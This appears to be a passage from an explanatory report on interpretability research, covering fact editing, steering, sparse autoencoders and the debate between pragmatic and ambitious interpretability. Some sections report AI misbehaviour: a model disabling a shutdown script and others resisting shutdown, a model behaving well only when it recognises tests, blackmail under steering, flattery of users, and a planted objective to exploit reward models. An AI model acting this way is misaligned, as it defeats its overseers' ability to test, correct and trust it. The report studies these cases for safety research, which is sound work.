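For instance, if restoring the activations in one layer raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.601, the effect is 0.6. A large effect suggests that those activations carry the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this told people where to edit. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and tried to replace each with a falsehood by editing different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

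rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before).

If the plan were sound, editing a layer would work best on facts that tracing locates in that layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

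These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, leaving 41.5 per cent unexplained, and tracing never added more than about three percentage points. It added only about that much even on a task that closely imitated tracing by training the model to give the true answer despite the noise.

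They suggest that a model builds up information gradually over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could hold a given fact, even if only some of them do.

### Does this count against the difference-making view?

Peter Lipton called causes "handles" because changing a cause can change its effect. The activations that tracing finds do affect the model's answer, since putting them back restores it, but finding them hardly helps anyone change it.

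One reason is that tracing and editing address different contrasts. Tracing explains why the model says "Seattle" rather than something else when noise has scrambled the question. Someone editing the model wants to know what would make it say "Rome" rather than "Seattle" when the question is clear. As with Peter Lipton's thermometer, a cause can explain one contrast but not another. Tracing also changes the activations in a single run, while editing changes weights that affect every run. On Woodward's theory these are interventions on different variables, and the best place for one need not be the best place for the other.

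So the result doesn't refute the claim that causes explain by making a difference, but it does weaken the argument that we should seek causes because they give us control. A plumber can stop the water running into a bath by closing any valve along the pipe. Someone who works out which tap the water is coming from has found a cause, but the valve in the street may still be easier to turn. Likewise, an engineer can control a model's answer without having located the fact, and locating it may not show the best way to change it. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether a cause they have found is also a good place to intervene.

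Tracing did have some practical use. According to Hase and colleagues, it helped show that the model's activations at the end of the subject's name are important, and ROME works better on average when it targets that position. They tested only simple facts in two models, so tracing might be a better guide to other kinds of behaviour.

### Steering a language model

Researchers can also leave the weights alone and change the activations while the model is writing. This is called *steering*. The simplest version adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer:

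h becomes h + αw,

where *w* is a direction that is supposed to stand for a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and α is how hard to push. One way to find *w* is to average the activations for texts about the bridge and subtract the average for other texts. We could also use the weights of a linear probe, or a pattern from a sparse autoencoder.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with prompting, which means telling the model in words to include the concept, and with *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on examples. The comparison used 500 concepts and two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with two and nine billion weights. Each method had to make the model include the concept in its replies to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction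 and being fluent.

The overall score for a reply was the harmonic mean of these three marks, which gives extra weight to low marks. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't score well just by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over.

They also tested how well each method *detected* a concept in a text. Here the score is the chance that the method ranks a text containing the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing would get 0.5. These are the average results for some of the methods:

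| Method | Detecting (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, a method from Wu and colleagues, learns a single direction for both detecting and steering.

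Prompting, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals, steered the model best. Internal methods had a small advantage in detecting concepts, but counting words worked nearly as well. The test may overstate how well word counts work, because a language model wrote the texts that contained the concepts and may have used certain words especially often.

The linear probe was almost the best method for detection and one of the worst for steering, though it used the same direction for both. Joshi and colleagues warn of this mismatch when researchers treat a concept they can read as one they can control. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose better patterns from the sparse autoencoder, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score fell slightly.

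The test may have been unfair to the sparse autoencoder. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from labels that a language model had written for the autoencoder's patterns, and they acknowledge that many of these labels described single words and missed more abstract ideas. If a label is wrong, turning up the pattern will have a different effect than the researcher expected, even if the pattern does control something.

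Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore tried another way of labelling the patterns. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which their writers tag with topics such as "baseball". A pattern matched a tag if it was active in most of the posts with that tag and in few others. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum, chose a steering strength for each one, and ran the AxBench test on the larger Gemma model. The sparse autoencoder still did worse than prompting, but in several forums it steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

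Part of the improvement may come from easier concepts, because prompting also did better on the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that steering now got the concept into the text about as often as prompting did, so easier concepts can't be the whole explanation. Still, LoRA was scored on the old concepts, and we don't know how much better it would have done on the new ones.

They also selected patterns without estimating how strongly each one affected the model's output, and the chosen patterns steered nearly as well. In this case, patterns that were good for reading a concept were also fairly good for controlling it. The linear probe in AxBench shows that this doesn't always hold.

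Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and doubt that it will replace prompting in products. They see more use for it in research. If turning up a pattern labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence for the label beyond the fact that the pattern was active in posts about baseball in one collection. On this view, steering is a way to check an explanation, whether or not the explanation is useful for controlling the model.

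We should also expect prompting to beat steering, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Steering might be more useful when instructions fail, for instance when a user persuades a model to ignore the company's rules. But AxBench tests only whether a method can add a harmless concept to a model's output, so a high score doesn't show how well the method would work against a user trying to defeat it.

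Interpretability can also give model designers control. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists cases in which analysis led to better models. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method for showing what influenced an image classifier, and it helped them find a version that beat the best classifiers of the time. More recently, studies of how language models copy earlier patterns in a text led to new model designs. Potts, who also worked on AxBench, counts informal analysis of a network's behaviour as interpretability, so a sceptic could accept his examples and still doubt that more elaborate methods have contributed much.

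### Finding what nobody thought to look for

A researcher needs labelled examples to build a probe, so it can find only what she has already thought of. The doctors in the pneumonia project learned about asthma because they could read a rule that nobody had asked for. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that this distinction explains the mixed record of sparse autoencoders, which may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. If they are right, AxBench and the harmful-request tests measured the wrong use of sparse autoencoders.

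In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and tested whether people could discover it. The objective concerned *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Researchers taught the model about mistakes that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. So it seems to have acquired a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly, not just a set of separate habits.

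Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then looked for anything worrying in the model and tried to find the cause. Three succeeded, using techniques including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and attempts to provoke the model into revealing behaviour.

This is the most direct evidence that people can discover a model's objective without being told what it is. The exercise had a right answer, so a satisfying but wrong explanation would have failed. It is weaker evidence for the value of sparse autoencoders in particular, because the teams had other tools and four teams are too few to separate the tools' effects. The researchers also planted the objective deliberately. One that arose by accident might leave fewer traces in the training data, or might not be a single thing that a team could name.

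Researchers can also test a discovery tool on artificial data whose true features they already know. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and first reported that sparse autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of the true features. In a later version of the paper, three of the four leading designs recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. Yet these designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, so reproducing the data well did not show that they had found the true features.

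This result limits what we can conclude from a search that finds nothing. A tool that recovers nine features in a hundred may still find something valuable and unexpected, which is all that Peng and colleagues need. But an auditor who uses it and finds no sign of deception has learned very little, because deception could easily be among the 91 features it missed. The result also comes from artificial data, and real language models may be easier or harder to analyse.

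Outside such exercises, people have mostly found problems in models by watching what the models do. Potts gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed the flattery in its replies. Its developers looked for the causes without a detailed account of its mechanisms, and fixed the problem by changing its training and system prompt. In August 2025, Potts wrote that he still knew of no success story in which interpretability had made AI safer. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

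### Representations a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) makes a stronger case that researchers can find important structure in a large model even when nobody put it there. The researchers looked for the representations that Anthropic's model Claude is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. They call these the *J-space*, after their method, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if we slightly changed each input.

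The study takes its main idea from the neuroscientific theory of the *global workspace*. According to this theory, people can report, hold in mind and reason with only a small part of what their brains process, and many different mental processes can use that part. Anthropic describes something similar in Claude. Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

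The researchers then prevented Claude from using the J-space. Claude could still converse fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Because most abilities survived, this is good evidence that the J-space matters for the harder tasks in particular. If every ability had failed, we might suspect that the researchers had just broken the model. The J-space patterns are also smaller than the model's other representations, so a researcher who looked only for the largest patterns could have missed them.

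The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache wrote a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They discussed it with one of the Anthropic researchers over several rounds in May and June 2026, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. This is a useful outside check, but not a replication of the experiment.

The blocking experiment contributes more to understanding than to control. It shows what Claude's harder reasoning depends on, but few people want a model without that reasoning. The J-space may turn out to be more useful for prediction, since a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer, and researchers might still be able to read representations of them in the J-space. To show this, researchers would have to compare predictions made from the J-space with predictions made from the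 written text or from an ordinary probe.

| Good | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | What these studies did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing a model's answers | Heat maps raised people's accuracy from 62 to 82 per cent on huskies and wolves (Colin and colleagues) | None of six methods helped with foxes (Colin and colleagues) | Large language models, or expert users |
| Foreseeing mistakes and misuse in new conditions | Causal features predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to causes (Huang and colleagues) | Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests (Smith and colleagues) | Tasks whose mechanism nobody has worked out |
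| Control | With better labels, sparse autoencoders steered about as well as a fine-tuning baseline (Jørgensen and Hansen) | Prompting steered better than every internal method (Wu and colleagues), and locating a fact barely helped to edit it (Hase and colleagues) | Steering a model while a user tries to defeat the steering |
| Discovery | Three of four teams found a hidden objective (Anthropic) | Most sparse autoencoders recovered under a tenth of the known features in artificial data (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) | Objectives that nobody planted |

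## Should interpretability aim at understanding or at measured usefulness?

Several interpretability teams have found that a simple prompt or probe often does a job better than a method meant to explain the model. A team that finds this can keep looking for explanations in the hope that they will matter later, or it can pick jobs worth doing and use whatever does them best. At the start of December 2025, one of the field's best-known teams announced that it had switched to the second approach, and this started an argument about what interpretability is for.

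### What Google DeepMind's team gave up

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that their team no longer aims to *reverse-engineer* neural networks completely, which would mean working out what every part of a network does. They now choose problems by how much solving them would help things go well with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. They call this *pragmatic interpretability*.

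The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. For much of 2024 it worked on sparse autoencoders and judged them by standard measures, such as how accurately they reproduced a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be, so the improvement was hard to interpret. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it tried to use sparse autoencoders and compared them with simpler methods.

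Complete reverse-engineering also still looks far off. One obstacle is *self-repair*. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the part seems to have done nothing, as in the earlier example of the second gunman. Meanwhile, models have begun to show behaviour that researchers could once only speculate about, such as detecting when somebody is testing them.

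The team thinks most people choosing their next project would do more good with a pragmatic one. But it wants some researchers to continue reverse-engineering, and it doesn't rule out that they will succeed.

### The test that a model saw through

Google DeepMind's main example is work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for *misaligned* behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, the rate unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. But the model had only become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. To stop this, Lindsey's team steered the model by subtracting a direction *w*, the difference between its activations for a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user.

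With this change, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and the direction *w* came from a single pair of prompts.

Steering the model took little understanding, but interpreting the 8 per cent takes more. If the change only stopped the model from noticing tests, the figure is an estimate of how it would behave when it believes the situation is real. If *w* also contains something that encourages bad behaviour, the change may have produced the misconduct it seemed to reveal. It would then not be an intervention in Woodward's sense. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility, though they don't think it is what happened. They also report that several directions stopped the model from *mentioning* tests without making it blackmail people more often.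 Lindsey's team therefore had to investigate further to learn which direction gave the more believable result.

### How a proxy task works

Nobody can yet try a method on the future systems it is meant for. The team therefore starts with a distant aim, which it calls a *North Star*, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. It then looks for a *proxy task* that researchers can attempt on today's models. A task is suitable only if success at it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star.

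A proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector might catch only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made up of such cases but miss any model that lies without writing that it will. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a method could do well on the task without achieving the aim.

A proxy task can be a prediction, such as "if we change X, Y will happen", rather than a practical job, as long as the prediction isn't only about the researchers' own concepts. For example, "this pattern seems to represent the concept of being tested" is weaker evidence than "steering with this direction makes the model blackmail people more often".

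For any task, the team tries the simplest methods first. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer when it learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, rather than driven by self-preservation. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining the model's internals.

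This is a good explanation by Peter Lipton's and Woodward's standards, because it identifies something that made the difference between resisting and complying. So a team can seek understanding without studying a model's internals, and it can also use the internals for other purposes. But Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, and the wording of the prompt can't explain why those models differed from Gemini.

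### Two weeks of curiosity

The pragmatic programme also allows research that starts from curiosity. The team recommends choosing a subject that is likely to matter, such as how models reason or why a real model deceived someone, and then spending a fixed time (its own target is two weeks) on whatever seems interesting. By then the researchers should look for a proxy task that confirms their findings. If they can't find one, they may extend the time once.

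One project compared a language model before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. The two versions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to reconsider. When given the "Wait", the earlier version could continue fairly well. Perhaps it could already reconsider, and the training taught it when to do so. To test this, the researchers had the earlier version generate the text and used the later one only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the later version's performance. Nobody needed the hybrid, but building it was a good test of the explanation because it could easily have failed.

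Lindsey leaves more room for curiosity. According to Google DeepMind, he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. In one of his projects, researchers studied what the "assistant" character of a chatbot is, and they worked for a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character, and only then asked whether they could use it to make a model harder to trick. A two-week limit with one extension might have ended the project too early. Nanda and colleagues think Lindsey's team can work under looser rules because it has excellent judgment and early access to models that hardly anyone has studied.

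### Could Newton have named a use?

Richard, a commenter on the essay, objected to choosing research by its expected impact. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He thinks such reasoning steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries.

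Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes a similar case with the history of glass. By 1600, glassmakers near Venice were making lenses for spectacles, which were very useful. In 1609 Galileo used such glass to build a better telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, with no practical reason, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance because it gives us a second example of intelligence, and one we can take apart. He wants researchers to ask what thinking is even if the answer has no use.

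Potts also lists fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption. These examples show that research can become important in ways nobody foresaw, but not how often this happens, since we remember Galileo and forget the people whose curiosity led nowhere. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove most of the progress in AI and so helped create the risks that safety researchers now want to reduce.

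Galileo's story also supports part of the pragmatic view. Bau revised his text after a reader reminded him that Galileo was not idly curious. Galileo hoped to shed light on the debate over whether the earth moves around the sun. His claim that Jupiter has moons was also testable, since anyone with a good enough telescope could look for them and might fail to find them. A funder who insisted on testable claims should have accepted his project, though one who insisted on practical uses would have turned it down.

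Potts published his answers to sceptics four months before the DeepMind essay, so they address more general doubts. Some sceptics think that faithful explanations of complex systems must themselves be too complex to use. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic and built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. Experiments are indeed easier on networks, but his argument is less encouraging about explanations, since people design a network's training and not what it learns. Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

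### The case for aiming at everything

A few days after the DeepMind announcement, Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time. If she instead uses a debugger, which lets her inspect the program as it runs, she may notice several false assumptions she didn't know she was making. Gao thinks understanding a network's mechanisms would help in the same way, especially when different hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour. It should also help with future models, because if we don't know why a fix works, we can't tell when it will stop working.

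Gao argues that ambitious research does have ways to measure progress. A well-known circuit from 2022, for a simple language task, contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. OpenAI's newer method explains tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the older circuit came from an ordinary model. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao knows of.

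Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed a similar hope in 2025. He wanted something like a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. But Anthropic's researchers also did the steering work that Nanda's team admires, so the dispute isn't simply between companies.

A commenter on Gao's post asks what full understanding could mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about the model, nobody could remember that much detail. If she can look things up, she still has to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates her answer, which again requires all the detail. If her answer only has to be more reliable than one from a simpler method, it is unclear why the research should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wants it to continue because it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems.

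This objection is convincing about *complete* understanding. But an engineer can know why a particular fix works without understanding the whole network, so Gao's argument about fixes mostly holds.

### Does the metric drive out understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by yogesh, argues that pragmatic interpretability combines two aims that don't fit together, learning something about a model and improving a measurement. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the pragmatic programme compares the results with those of simple methods that avoid this work. Projects will therefore survive if they beat the simple methods, whether or not anyone has understood anything. The essay advises researchers to commit to one aim or the other.

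Google DeepMind's essay partly answers the worry. It says that a new method must beat simple ones, while an explanation mainly has to make predictions that come true. But it adds that the contributions that matter for safety are mostly methods, and that explanations must be relevant to safety. A correct explanation with no bearing on safety would probably lose its place in the programme, so the worry is justified for that kind of research. Still, the advice to choose one aim seems wrong, because in the shutdown study the same experiment explained the model's behaviour and showed how to change it.

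*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* gives the example of using one language model to describe another's activations. The description may include thoughts that the activations don't contain. Requiring it to yield predictions would help. If the description says that the second model suspects a test, removing that suspicion should change what that model does. Barez and colleagues recommend similar checks for models that explain themselves, such as removing whatever the explanation cites, rephrasing the question, and comparing the answer with evidence from other methods.

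A practical test can reveal a failure, but researchers need an explanation to know what to change. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) supports practical tests because they expose failures that internal scores hide. But it disagrees with people who blamed sparse autoencoders when probes built on them failed on new kinds of data. It argues that the training examples had not determined which features should carry over to new data, so the fault did not lie with sparse autoencoders as such. If this is right, better examples might help more than a different method.

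### Six programmes

The choice is wider than pragmatic or ambitious. Barez and colleagues sort current research into six programmes:

| Programme | What its researchers want | How they judge progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety measures soon, without complete understanding | Performance on proxy tasks |
| Ambitious | A complete account of the causes inside a model | Whether the account is faithful and people can use it to simulate the model |
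| Developmental | To know how abilities and mechanisms form during training | Whether measurable changes in training match the formation of mechanisms |
| Across time | To foresee and shape what training will produce | Accuracy of forecasts and success of interventions |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Agreement between a model's reports and its mechanisms |
| Automated | Analysis on a scale that people could not manage | Coverage, faithfulness and robustness |

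They judge the ambitious programme most robust against a model that tries to deceive its investigators, and the introspective and automated programmes least robust. These are assessments rather than measurements, and the ambitious programme's best results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings. Research across time offers a chance to prevent bad behaviour before a model learns it, which the other programmes mostly lack. For example, one study found that activations measured before further training can predict how well aligned a model will be afterward.

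Barez and colleagues conclude that no programme is best for every purpose, and that dividing resources among them seems to be a non-technical problem.

### What Douglas and Peter Lipton would say

Douglas's account supports the demand that an explanation of a model should lead to new predictions, but not a demand for immediate use. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in 1758. It did, about seventy years after Newton had published, and the prediction met no practical need. Douglas also gives no reason to expect a good prediction within two weeks.

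Peter Lipton remarked that we can't foresee which causes we will one day control. This is a reason to study networks broadly, because a mechanism that looks like a curiosity today may be one that an engineer needs to change in a later model. But the same reasoning would justify studying any mechanism for any length of time, so it can't help a researcher decide when to stop.

With a time limit, she knows when to drop an idea, but the right limit depends on facts that neither philosopher supplies. Suppose that one idea in ten is good and that she has 40 weeks. She can try 20 ideas for two weeks each, or four ideas for ten weeks each. If good ideas show promise within two weeks, she will find an average of two with the short limit and 0.4 with the long one. If they take ten weeks, she will find none with the short limit and an average of 0.4 with the long one. Nobody knows which case is closer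 to interpretability as a whole, and it probably varies from problem to problem. The DeepMind team accepts longer limits where experiments are slow.

One commenter suggested a more flexible rule, under which researchers could continue without a proxy task if they explained both why one is hard to find and why the work is still worth doing. Someone replied that this was reasonable but a high bar. The rule requires researchers to give reasons that others can dispute, but they must still judge how much a discovery would be worth.

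### What would count as success?

The dispute is easier to work through if we ask what each benefit of explanation would require. The table below is this report's own inference from the philosophy and the experiments, and none of the researchers discussed here has proposed it as a standard.

| Good | What interpretability would have to deliver | Form of explanation | A test that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
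| Foreseeing new behaviour | Knowledge of what a behaviour depends on that still holds in unfamiliar conditions | A causal generalisation with stated limits | People write down predictions for a new kind of input before anyone runs the model. They must do better than people who have only past test results or a simple probe. |
| Control | Something engineers can change, and knowledge of what else will change with it | Why the model does this *rather than* what we want | Engineers make the change on new inputs. It must work better than prompting or retraining, or have fewer side effects. |
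| Discovery of unsuspected causes | Causes that nobody had thought to look for | A readable account whose categories nobody chose in advance | Investigators examine models with planted faults and sound models, without knowing which are which. They must find the faults and clear the sound models. |
| Grounds for contesting a decision | The facts and the rule that decided the case, and the reason for the rule | Why this outcome rather than the one the person wanted, together with a justification | People use the explanations to challenge a mixture of right and wrong decisions. They must get more of the wrong ones corrected than people who know only the outcome. |
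| Understanding for its own sake | A simpler account of how the network works | A mechanism that matches the network's steps and fits with accounts of other networks | Researchers predict the effects of interventions that they did not use to build the account. It must do better than rival accounts. |

Interpretability methods should be compared with simple methods when the aim is foresight or control, because only the result matters there. That comparison is wrong when the aim is understanding, because a prompt may change a model's behaviour better than intervening on a circuit does and still not offer a competing explanation of how the model works.

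The test of discovery should include models without faults as well as faulty ones. If five models out of ten have planted faults, a team that reports a fault in every model will find all five but also raise five false alarms. In Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise, every team examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the exercise could not measure how often investigators report one that isn't there.

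Pragmatic and ambitious researchers rarely discuss contesting a decision in their dispute, because they mostly have the safety of future systems in mind. Bau comes closest when he says that the most important interpretability research helps people understand more, but he is thinking of human knowledge in general. A method could do well on every proxy task for AGI and still be useless to somebody contesting the loss of her job. The test in the table also covers only part of what she needs, since no experiment can justify the rule behind the decision.

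Even people who want understanding for its own sake need a test of it, because it is easy to feel that we understand something when we don't. A test can show whether they understand, but not whether the understanding is worth having. Zhong and colleagues' account of the Pizza algorithm did well on such a test, because it fitted the mistakes of a damaged network better than the Clock account did. That doesn't make the account useful in practice, since nobody needs a neural network for the task it explains, which is addition modulo 59.
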